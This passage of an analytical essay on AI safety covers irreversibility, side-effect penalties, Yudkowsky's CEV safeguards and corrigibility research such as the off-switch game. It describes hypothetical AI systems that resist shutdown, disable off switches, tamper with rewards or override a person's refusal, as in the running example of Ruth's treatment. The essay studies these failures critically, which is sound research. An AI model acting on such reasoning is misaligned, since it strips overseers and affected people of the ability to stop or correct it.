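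An error is corrected only if someone notices it and can reverse it. If people notice 80 per cent of errors and can reverse 70 per cent of the ones they notice, they correct 56 per cent, and the act's net value is just below zero. Tom's death was easy to detect and impossible to reverse, while the opposite was true of Ruth and her pill. An AI that is excellent at either detection or reversal but poor at the other can do worse than one that is fairly good at both.

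The calculation also assumes that bad errors are as easy to correct as mild ones. The average loss is still 200 if half the errors cause a loss of 20 and the other half a loss of 380. If people catch all the mild errors and none of the severe ones, they still correct half of them, but the expected value is −10.25, barely better than with no correction. Assuming that severe errors are harder to correct seems more realistic for an AI that acts on people's minds, because the acts that change people most are also the most likely to stop them from complaining. A builder's report that users caught and reversed most of an AI's errors is therefore weak evidence of safety unless we also know which errors they missed.

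A complaint can also be mistaken. If people also undo a tenth of the good acts, with the same loss of 5 each, the value of perfectly correcting the real errors falls from +8.5 to +7.15. That drop is small here, which suggests that when errors do this much harm, the AI should readily reverse itself even on a weak complaint.

### What waiting is worth

The AI could also wait to act until it knows more. Economists worked out the value of waiting for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area whose future value was uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

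In a simplified version with made-up figures, a government can dam a valley now or in ten years. The dam yields 20 in the first decade and 80 afterwards. The untouched valley will be worth either 0 or 150 after that decade, with equal chances. Nobody knows which yet, but everyone will by then.

- Building now gives 100.
- Promising never to build gives 75 on average, so a government that compares only these two options builds.
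- Waiting ten years and then choosing gives 80 if the valley turns out to be worthless and 150 if it turns out to be precious, which averages 115.

So the government should wait, even though building now is better than never building. The calculation uses plain averages, so this result doesn't depend on the government disliking risk. Waiting is better because the government can still build later if the valley proves worthless, whereas building now can't be undone if the valley proves precious.

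The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. In the example, a government that delayed would get at most 80, by building after the delay, if it had no prospect of learning. Learning raises this to 115, so the quasi-option value is 35. This measure is easily confused with one from the investment literature, named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the two. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one preserves the ecosystem, whereas the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of preserving it when one expects to learn. In the example, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 15, because the delay also gives up 20 from the dam's first decade. An AI deciding whether to wait needs this net figure.

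Waiting has this value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The last is often missing when an AI extrapolates someone's wishes. Waiting a year may well show whether Ruth's treatment dulls the pleasure of music, and whether she cancelled her hospital appointments out of fear, but it may show nothing about which argument the simulated Ruth ought to hear first. An AI that puts off the treatment until it has answered that question could be waiting for information that never comes. It would then need another reason to leave her alone, such as her refusal.

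Acting on a small scale is often a better way to learn than waiting. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some of the standard conclusions need changing when a developer can choose any amount of development instead of all or nothing. Ruth could learn what it is like to be calm from a month on the low dose, but not from waiting. Similarly, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made.

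### Two penalties for closing off options

Computer scientists have tried to make machines cautious about irreversible acts without telling them which acts those are. Their test subjects were reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. If the reward is for crossing a room and doesn't mention the vase in the way, the agent has no reason not to break it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

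reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the state that the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Their penalty, *relative reachability*, is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It ranges from 0, if the agent can't reach x, to 1, if it is already there. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to other states, and gains in access don't cancel losses.

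Relative reachability averages over all states, so its penalty is larger when an action cuts off more of them. In one test, a box blocks the agent's route. Pushing the box down is quicker but jams it permanently in a corner, while pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't return to exactly the state it started from. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, therefore gives both moves the maximum of 1, and the agent takes the short route. If there were 100 possible states, and jamming the box cut off 40 of them while the safer push cut off 2, the relative reachability penalties would be 0.40 and 0.02.

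The choice of baseline mattered just as much. In one test, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. An agent that used the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted caused a different fault. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The best results came from *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. To catch delayed effects, the program also runs both versions forward in time. With this baseline, relative reachability passed the sushi, vase and box tests.

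Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. They start from a robot that breaks expensive factory equipment because its designers specified the wrong reward. The designers can correct the reward, but if the damage has ruled out what they really wanted, the correction is "futile". The robot can't protect the right goal directly because nobody has told it what that is. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, protects its ability to pursue a set of other goals instead:

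penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent divides the penalty by the total it could score across the goals after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts that from its reward. Suppose an agent could score 10, 10 and 20 on three other goals after doing nothing, and 4, 10 and 21 after some action. The penalty is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, or 0.175 after dividing by 40. The gain of 1 counts against the action as much as a loss of 1 would. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids shutdown gains abilities by doing so.

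Turner and colleagues generated the other goals at random, and as few as five were enough to stop the agent from wedging a crate in a corner. Their explanation is that damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once, including the right one. The full method got the best outcome in all five of their tests, whereas an ordinary agent jammed the crate, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. Relative reachability, with the older inaction baseline, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues thought it failed because of that baseline and because it ignored gains, and they expected it to pass all five tests if it used their choices on both.

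All these experiments took place in gridworlds, small boards on which a program moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact form of their penalty isn't practical for anything more complex, because calculating it requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other.

Either penalty would give an AI some reason not to treat Ruth. The permanent treatment cuts off every future in which she keeps her temper, while the month-long dose cuts off hardly any, and this holds even if the AI is wrong about what she wants. But a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues designed theirs so that an agent told to make an omelette would still break the eggs. An AI that mistakenly believes Ruth would value calm enormously will treat her for the same reason. The formula also measures which states the agent can reach, rather than which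 ones Ruth can. If only the AI can supply the pill, her temper counts as recoverable even if she keeps asking and the AI keeps refusing. And the basic formula gives every state equal weight, so a chair that no one can move back may matter as much as a change in Ruth. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the weights from human feedback, which would make the penalty depend again on knowing what people value.

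### What recent work has added

Ranking an AI's goals can stop a large reward from justifying an irreversible act. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks caution about reversibility above the assigned task, so the AI pursues the task only as far as the higher goals allow. This would restrain the AI that is confident but wrong about Ruth, but it could also restrain one that is rightly confident that a patient needs a leg amputated. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers and adjust the weight of the penalty according to observed losses. This suits cases where early losses are visible and tolerable.

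In other recent work on software agents that people already use, Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings of how far an agent could undo the effects of 536 software tools. Sufi then reviewed a sample with an AI's help and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the draft and 67 were in a class that is harder to undo. The review was not independent, so it doesn't measure the draft's accuracy. But it suggests that careful people can disagree about whether an agent can undo a software command, often because they disagree about who might have seen the result. People would probably disagree more about whether an agent's effects on a person's character can be undone.

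### The cost of doing nothing

With the stepwise baseline, neither relative reachability nor attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Its actions are compared with that crash, so it could spill coffee all over the car without penalty. The same fault is more serious in a hospital, where an AI that lets a patient die by doing nothing gets no penalty. If it saves him, attainable utility preservation may even penalize it for the change. Relative reachability is more lenient because it ignores gains.

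Waiting is also irreversible for people who die in the meantime. Yudkowsky gave this as one of his motives for building such an AI, since he thought the lives of the six billion people then alive were in jeopardy. If leaving someone alone has a value of −50 for them, the permanent act in the earlier example is the better choice, because its value is −11.

This objection defeats any rule that an AI must never do what it can't undo, but not the argument about the value of waiting, which already takes the losses from delay into account. The OECD makes the same point about policy, where some of the money spent on preventing environmental damage can't be recovered, just as the environment can't. So the decision has to depend on the size and likelihood of the losses.

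Suppose an AI has a new drug that it expects to save 1,000 lives a month. There is a 10 per cent chance that it has misjudged the drug, which would then kill 100,000 people before anyone could stop it. Six months of trials would show whether it has. Waiting for them would lead to 5,400 deaths on average (a 90 per cent chance of losing 6,000 lives), and releasing the drug now would lead to 10,000, so the AI should wait. If the chance of misjudgment is 2 per cent, the averages are 5,880 deaths from waiting and 2,000 from release, so it should release the drug now. The two are equal at about 5.7 per cent. An AI that overestimates its own reliability will therefore tend to conclude, with figures to support it, that waiting would kill more people than releasing the drug.

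Under the economists' conditions, a delay is worth something only while somebody is learning from it. Some would say that any delay is worth it when the whole future is at stake. Yudkowsky, who cared about both present and future people, compared the six billion then alive with trillions of possible future lives and wrote that the future might seem far weightier. That comparison could justify keeping people waiting for as long as any doubt remained. But builders who ask people to wait, when some will die waiting, should be able to say what they expect to learn and by when.

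### How long a mistake could last

The case for long delays is strongest if a mistake could become permanent for a whole civilisation. *What is lock-in?*, a forum post, collects several definitions of lock-in. Under one, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel gives a narrower definition, in which an artificial general intelligence has become the single highest decision-maker in the world and its values never change.

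People have founded many regimes that they meant to last forever, and none has. Founders die, their successors disagree, and officials bend the rules. In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove these causes of change. They say it would make it technically possible to preserve detailed statements of almost any set of values without loss, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. The claim about preservation is easy to believe. Unlike a dead founder's convictions, an AI's goals are stored as data, so guardians can keep many copies, compare them and repair any that have changed.

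William MacAskill's 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds further causes, including settling space and designing new kinds of beings. He considers such events likely enough to matter, though not certain. The essay responds to the view that the effects of present choices fade with time.

There are good reasons to doubt the case for lock-in. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in as a weak point of his own argument in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since written one, but it claims only that lock-in would be feasible, and many feasible things never happen. Riedel's definition assumes both a single dominant AI and values that stay fixed, but rivals might prevent any one AI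 from dominating. Preserving a rule exactly also doesn't settle how to apply it in situations its writers never imagined. The institution could preserve the judge along with the rule, but a judge that never changes may handle new cases badly, with nobody able to replace it.

An AI that follows people's extrapolated wishes could escape lock-in by replacing its own procedure, but only if the part that decides when to replace it is sound. Yudkowsky guessed that people might deliberately make some rules permanent, through a bill of rights that bound all later systems even if people changed their minds, because they would rather give up the future than allow certain things in it.

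The dispute about millions of years matters less for the people affected than it may seem to. If an arrangement prevented anyone from reversing Ruth's treatment for sixty years, the treatment would already be permanent for her.

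## Safeguards built into the extrapolation itself

An AI that acts on people's extrapolated wishes needs a way to catch mistakes before it acts, because some are permanent. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed several safeguards, most of which depend on the AI's own forecast of what people would object to. One depends on a person who can say no. He complained that others who wrote moral principles for an AI never asked what would happen if they had picked the wrong ones.

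### The escape hatch and predicted regret

If people, on reflection, would not want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI replaces itself with whatever they would prefer or shuts down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky called this an *escape hatch*. He stressed that it needs no special code, because an AI whose whole goal is to do what people would want must also work out whether they would want it running. In one of his examples, the AI learns to predict people's moral judgements, then predicts that they wouldn't want a mere machine without an immortal soul to do this, and so it stops.

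The escape hatch opens only when extrapolated humankind rejects the system as a whole. It doesn't help Ruth, the violinist whom the AI made permanently calmer after she refused. Most people might be delighted with an AI that had cured cancer, and their extrapolated selves would keep it running even if it had badly misjudged her.

*Predicted regret* applies to particular rules and acts. The AI predicts errors, unforeseen consequences and future moral revulsion, and changes its conduct before they happen. As Yudkowsky put it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". He had in mind slavery, which once seemed normal, and wanted the AI to extrapolate far enough to find which of our own customs would horrify us in the same way. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

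This would protect Ruth if the AI foresaw that she would miss her temper, but not if the treatment also removed her capacity to miss it, because the AI would then correctly predict no regret. The AI could instead consider how the untreated Ruth would judge her treated life, but its builders would have to specify that question, since checking only for later regret would not cover it.

The forecast is also circular, a problem Yudkowsky had not solved. What people will regret depends on what the AI does, which in turn depends on what it expects them to regret. Unless the programmers specify which calculation comes first, the AI could loop forever.

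### Why a "no" was to need less agreement

Yudkowsky originally wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" It would need strong agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to steer humanity towards a particular future, but less to rule one out. When a wish was unpredictable, self-contradictory or far from anything people now understand, the AI would discount a "yes" more heavily than a "no".

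He gave the example of an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't follow. He thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably would justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI counts a wish at that distance at 20 per cent of its strength if the wish is for doing something and at 70 per cent if it is for preventing something. A wish of strength 80 then scores 16 as a "yes" and 56 as a "no". If the threshold is 50, only the "no" has any effect.

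The asymmetry limits the damage from strange and ambitious plans, but it doesn't prevent mistaken prohibitions. An AI that wrongly banned a safe vaccine could kill as many people as one that released a harmful drug. The AI also has to decide what counts as a "no". It would need strong agreement to treat Ruth if it described the treatment as something it does to her, but less if it described the treatment as preventing a future in which she drives away her friends.

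Yudkowsky withdrew these rules, among others, from the initial dynamic because they would have made it too hard to replace. He noted that compromise is especially hard to escape, since people would have to compromise on how to get rid of it. He now thought that a sufficiently strong win might have to be enough to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

His reason is a good one, but while resistance to change makes a bad first procedure harder to replace, it also protects people from a bad replacement. With the asymmetry withdrawn, a faulty extrapolation that strongly favours some drastic step faces one less obstacle.

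### Stopping when the answer is unclear

Yudkowsky proposed that a young AI, still under its programmers' supervision, should not guess when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. He used "chaos" to mean the combination of spread (unpredictability) and muddle (self-contradiction). The AI should instead leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If humankind's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the whole attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

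He thought a rough estimate might be enough, such as the AI being 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposition. He also allowed the AI to try a few reasonable ways of putting the question, such as extrapolating further or evaluating things in a different order, provided that this did not force agreement where none existed.

How much this safeguard catches depends on which uncertainty the AI measures. If the AI simulates Ruth hearing the two arguments about the treatment in both orders, it finds that her conclusions differ and stops. It would find no such chaos from a single run. Even many simulations will miss an error that they all share. If every simulated Ruth wrongly believes that the treatment leaves her pleasure in music intact, they may all agree, and the AI will find no chaos.

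### The Last Judge and the veto of the past

The *Last Judge* is a real person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome before the programmers set the AI running permanently. The Judge can answer only yes or no and cannot suggest changes. In Arbital's version, the Judge is a volunteer in a room with explosives that would go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the Judge saw.

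Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, even though looking before launching seems prudent. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thought most abolitionists, though perhaps glad that slavery had ended, would recoil from interracial marriage and might even doubt abolition if it led there. He considered it guaranteed that something in humanity's future will horrify us too, however good that future is. A Judge who rejects everything shocking will therefore reject good futures as well as bad ones.

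A more tolerant Judge would still face hard cases. Yudkowsky noted that a six-month-old has no wish to grow into a human adult, so an AI that followed each infant's own extrapolated wishes might turn the infant into something else. The Judge might then see the parents weeping, but also read wise-sounding arguments for why this was right. Yudkowsky did not expect that outcome, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

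The Judge cannot catch a flaw that the preview doesn't show. The preview is a forecast by the system being judged, so if the forecast is wrong, the Judge may approve a pleasant future that won't happen. The Judge also looks only once and has no power after the launch. Yudkowsky had not decided whether to require a Judge. His general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do, and he expected a finished theory of safe AI to establish how to verify that.

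### An off switch but no steering wheel

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers may refuse to run the AI, but they may not adjust its conduct once it is running. A programmer who keeps correcting a running CEV until he likes the results is using it to rule the world, whereas stopping the project gives him no such power and, Yudkowsky argued, leaves humanity no worse off than before. That is true compared with a world where nobody built the AI, but not if people die who would have lived under a good one. He also expected the off switch to be temporary, since the programmers must eventually make their last decision and give up their special role.

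An off switch gives the programmers crude control over the outcome if they can use it repeatedly. Choosing one of three candidate procedures gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, and choosing one of sixteen gives them 4 bits. Yudkowsky would have allowed about three tries, and thought that anyone who needed more was incompetent. According to Arbital, the version that passes after a dozen tries will probably be the first one whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

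Suppose that each candidate has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, a 70 per cent chance of having a visible flaw and a 20 per cent chance of having only hidden flaws. The Judge rejects every candidate with a visible flaw and passes the rest. With one try, there is a 20 per cent chance of launching a flawed AI and a 10 per cent chance of launching a sound one. With up to twelve tries, those chances rise to about 66 and 33 per cent. In both cases, two thirds of the candidates that pass are flawed, so the extra tries make a launch more likely without making the launched AI any safer.

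Arbital also describes a check that doesn't require anyone to preview the result. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, and their extrapolated selves would vote yes or no on the result of extrapolating all humankind. If they voted no, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. If they voted no again, the AI would shut down. Having extrapolated selves vote keeps the contributors' present prejudices out of the decision, but the check then uses the same method of extrapolation as the result it is supposed to check.

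### The circularity objection

The same weakness affects every safeguard that relies on the AI's forecasts. The objection has two premises and two steps:

1. The AI corrects itself when it predicts that people would object.
2. It derives that prediction from its extrapolation of what they would want.
3. An error in the extrapolation can therefore distort the predicted objection as well as the predicted wish.
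4. So the AI can misjudge people and, because of the same error, foresee no objection.

The AI could also listen to people who actually object, so one might reject the first premise. Yudkowsky said that the rules change if people scream. But he also said that a person's immediate decision carries only some weight in the extrapolation, and that a forecast of their later horror may outweigh it. The AI therefore has to interpret a protest as evidence, and it may attribute Ruth's protest to her supposed fear of hospitals.

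Yudkowsky's *Collective Volition*, a mailing-list message of 12 June 2004, makes the objection harder to answer. In it, the AI treats its own decisions as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide, rather than treating humankind's extrapolated will as something outside itself to satisfy. Yudkowsky had a good reason for this design, since an AI that simply tried to satisfy people's desires might alter people to make their desires easier to satisfy. But the design leaves the AI with no independent statement of humankind's decision against which to check its own.

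The objection is more serious the more often one fault affects both the decision and the alarm. Suppose 10 per cent of an AI's decisions are errors, and its alarm catches 80 per cent of the errors it can in principle detect. If it can detect all of them, 2 per cent of decisions are uncaught errors. If half the errors are undetectable because the same fault affects the alarm, the figure is 6 per cent. If nine tenths are, it is 9.2 per cent, close to the 10 per cent there would be with no alarm.

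The safeguard would still work if the AI made a mistake in carrying out a wish, because the AI can compare its orders with the result. Errors in its facts, its model of the person or its idealising procedure are dangerous because they affect both the wish it predicts and the objection that should reveal the mistake.

Yudkowsky replies that a roughly right procedure can repair itself, since each improved version can be used to work out again what procedure people would want. The programmers cannot start by asking what wiser people would mean by wisdom, because that requires already knowing what wisdom is. They can ask what people would mean by it if they knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to those wiser people, keeping track of the growing distance from the original people.

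This reply assumes that the procedure's initial error is small enough for rewriting to reduce it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each rewrite turns an error of size *e* into 2*e*². An error that starts at 0.4 shrinks to 0.32, then 0.20, then 0.08, then about 0.01. One that starts at 0.6 grows to 0.72 and then 1.04. The AI might regard every rewrite as an improvement in both cases, because it judges each new version by the standards of the old one.

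So the reply depends on the first procedure starting on the right side of a threshold, and nobody knows where that threshold is. It also depends on the fault being outside the part that evaluates repairs, and on the AI doing nothing permanent to people before the repairs are finished. Yudkowsky accepted that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and he didn't mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. But a bad end point can also be the best by its own standard. His reply gives some reason to expect small errors to shrink, but it gives the AI no way to tell, by its own standard, whether its error is small.

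### Corrigibility

The alternative is *deference*, in which the AI lets a person stop or overrule it. Research on this grew out of a 2015 paper on *corrigibility* by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes their definition, under which a corrigible AI "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" even though rational agents have a default incentive to resist. An AI can have that incentive without a survival instinct, because an AI with almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal.

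*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists the usual requirements for a corrigible AI. It should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and it should neither prevent anyone from pressing the button nor cause them to press it. It should also ensure that any new agents it creates are corrigible, and otherwise pursue its goal as usual.

These requirements conflict. If the AI values shutdown less than carrying on, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, and if it values shutdown more, it has a reason to press the button itself. Soares and his colleagues tried to avoid both problems by adjusting the AI's goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues reported in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that the best Soares's group could achieve was an AI indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

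*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an AI never cause a shutdown request, because it might be good for an AI to encourage such a request if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. It also requires the AI to accept shutdown only in specified circumstances. That seems sensible for an AI that runs ventilators, where an abrupt stop could kill patients. But if the AI itself judges whether the circumstances apply, its errors of judgement also affect whether it shuts down when asked.

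### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the AI a reason of its own to defer to a person. In their game, the AI's objective is to do whatever is good for her, but it is uncertain exactly what that is. It can act at once without letting her intervene, tell her its plan and wait for her decision, or switch itself off.

Suppose the act is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She knows which it is, but the AI doesn't.

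- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, because she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The AI therefore does best to keep its off switch working and let her use it. In general, the advantage of deferring to a perfectly rational person over the next best choice is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0) }

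where U is the value of the act to her. The first term is the expected benefit that the AI would lose by switching off, here 6. The second is the expected harm that it would do by acting at once, here 8. The smaller of the two is 6.

A confident AI still has a reason to defer, but a weaker one. If the chance that the act is good rises to 0.99, deferring is worth 9.9, only 0.2 more than acting at once. People make mistakes, and these can outweigh such a small advantage. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring in the original example is worth 6 − 14*e*, which beats switching off as long as she errs less than about 43 per cent of the time. In the confident example, deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, which is less than the 9.7 from acting at once if she errs more than about 2 per cent of the time.

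Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. If a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They studied a person who is less likely to err when more is at stake and, for an AI whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, derived

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ is the AI's best estimate of the act's value and σ² measures its uncertainty. E[π′] measures how much more readily the person allows an act as its value to her increases, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The AI therefore does better to defer when it is unsure and her choices reflect her interests. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and any kind of human irrationality, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

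For an AI that extrapolates people's wishes, cases like the toddler's are normal. Its builders gave it the job because they think people often misjudge what they would want on reflection. When Ruth refuses, the AI may therefore give her refusal about as much weight as the toddler's. The builders could make the AI less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has.

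### When the AI's model is wrong

The off-switch result assumes that the AI has a correct picture of what the person might value. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when a programming error breaks that assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns its goal from what a person does.)

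In the example above, suppose that a programmer gets one sign wrong, so that the AI counts the loss of 20 as a gain of 20. It now expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 from acting at once and only 6 from deferring, although the true expected value of acting at once is still −2. If she tells it to stop, it correctly infers that the act is the second kind, and its estimate of the value of going ahead rises from 14 to 20.

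Carey's example gives the AI a 10 per cent chance of such an error. In half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50, so the person loses 2.5 on average from such errors, while the most she can gain is 2. No strategy of hers makes the game worth playing, and adding an ordinary off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores it. If the engineers directly build the AI to obey the switch, she can expect a gain of 0.9, but that gain is secure only if the AI has no incentive to avoid situations in which the switch works. Carey found that rewarding the AI for shutting down does not reliably remove this incentive, and can make a correctly working AI shut down for no reason.

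Testing the AI first may not reveal the error either. In one proposal, the AI follows orders for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. Carey imagines an AI that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under one name. It sees the person choose "the action" every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then performs the bad action.

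Carey's remedy is a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The AI must have no incentive to remove or ignore it and should have a slight incentive to keep it, even if the programmers got its values or beliefs wrong. This seems right in principle, since a last-resort safeguard should depend as little as possible on anything that may have failed. Carey thought such a design was feasible but did not supply one.

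The later paper *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that the off-switch result requires an AI that is already trying to serve a human's interests, which is itself an unsolved problem. It offers a method for changing any goal into one that accepts updates, and claims that the method works even when the AI knows that it exists and can be shut down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the 2025 paper that ranks an AI's goals, proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of the usual requirements across a broad class of decision problems. In these problems, the AI earns nothing once it shuts down, while tampering with the reward earns more than twice as much per step as the task ever could. Any proposed solution therefore has to use something other than a single reward, give up a requirement, or fail in some of these problems.

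### When the AI has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the AI's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the AI had other sources, it might prefer to use them and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach.

Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is right and considers each equally likely. It starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers coming to shut it down, and concludes that the right goal is the second or the third. Suppose, for illustration, that a compromise between those two would score 40, measured by the right goal, while shutting down and letting people pursue the right goal themselves would score 60. The AI therefore accepts shutdown. But if it could stay on, learn which goal is right and then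 pursue it better than people can, it might expect to score 100. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

This is harmless if the AI will end up with the right goal, because stopping it would leave people worse off. The danger is that none of the goals it considers may be right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. What people tell it about colours may help it choose one, but will not make it reconsider the paperclips.

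Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that such an AI has a wrong list of possible goals, which is a separate problem from deference. If the right goal is on the list and the AI learns properly, it will refuse shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake. Critics agree that the list is wrong, but say they wanted deference to protect people in that case. The critics have the stronger argument about correcting mistakes, since people don't need to correct an AI that has the right goal and serves it well.

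Making the AI permanently uncertain doesn't solve the problem. Arbital points out that if the AI can learn nothing about the right goal from human behaviour, it has no reason to defer to humans. Once it decides that no further evidence could help, it will act on the average of the remaining possibilities, just as if it had a fixed goal.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes one way doubt can remain. If every action that is best for one goal is also among the best for another, seeing such an action cannot make the AI certain of the first goal, even if the person always chooses perfectly. Suppose that Ruth would only play the violin this evening if she wanted music, but that playing and reading would be equally good if she wanted to be alone. An AI that thought the two goals equally likely and then saw her play would put the probability that she wanted music at two thirds.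 It could ask her which she wanted. If it can't ask, or doesn't believe her answer, it will have to act on these probabilities.

An AI that carries out CEV would aim to learn as much as it can from a detailed model of each person's mind. By the time it proposes to treat Ruth, it may already have predicted and explained her refusal. It then learns nothing new when she actually refuses, so it has no reason to stop under the off-switch argument. If its explanation is wrong, some other rule is needed to make it stop when she refuses.

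### When the person sees less than the AI

Deference also becomes less attractive to the AI when it knows things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied this with an assistant that helps someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant receives code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values:

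| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, she does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average outcome is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = +1 over the four equally likely cases. They do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and waits only with the new code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = +1.75. So the assistant will sometimes act without asking her, even though it shares her interests exactly and she is perfectly rational.

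Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make all the decisions. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. Letting them communicate through a limited channel can have the same effect, although more communication never lowers the value they can achieve together. An engineer who tells the user a little more to encourage deference could therefore reduce it.

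The +10 and −20 example changes in the same way if the AI knows whether an act is good or bad and the person doesn't. She would stop every act, because the acts are worth −2 on average, so deferring to her yields 0. An AI that performs only the good acts, without asking, averages +6. But an AI that merely believes it can tell good acts from bad would reason the same way, and she can't tell the two AIs apart.

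If the AI can tell her everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision. With the files, the AI can do that in one sentence about the code. But she couldn't understand an explanation of a long-distance extrapolation, so she would still know less than the AI after hearing it.

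## The argument that consent must come first

If an AI has already predicted Ruth's refusal and put it down to fear, uncertainty about what she wants won't make it stop. Its builders could instead give it a rule that it must have her permission. *Prior consent* is informed, voluntary and competent permission that the affected person gives before the act. The argument for requiring it has three premises:

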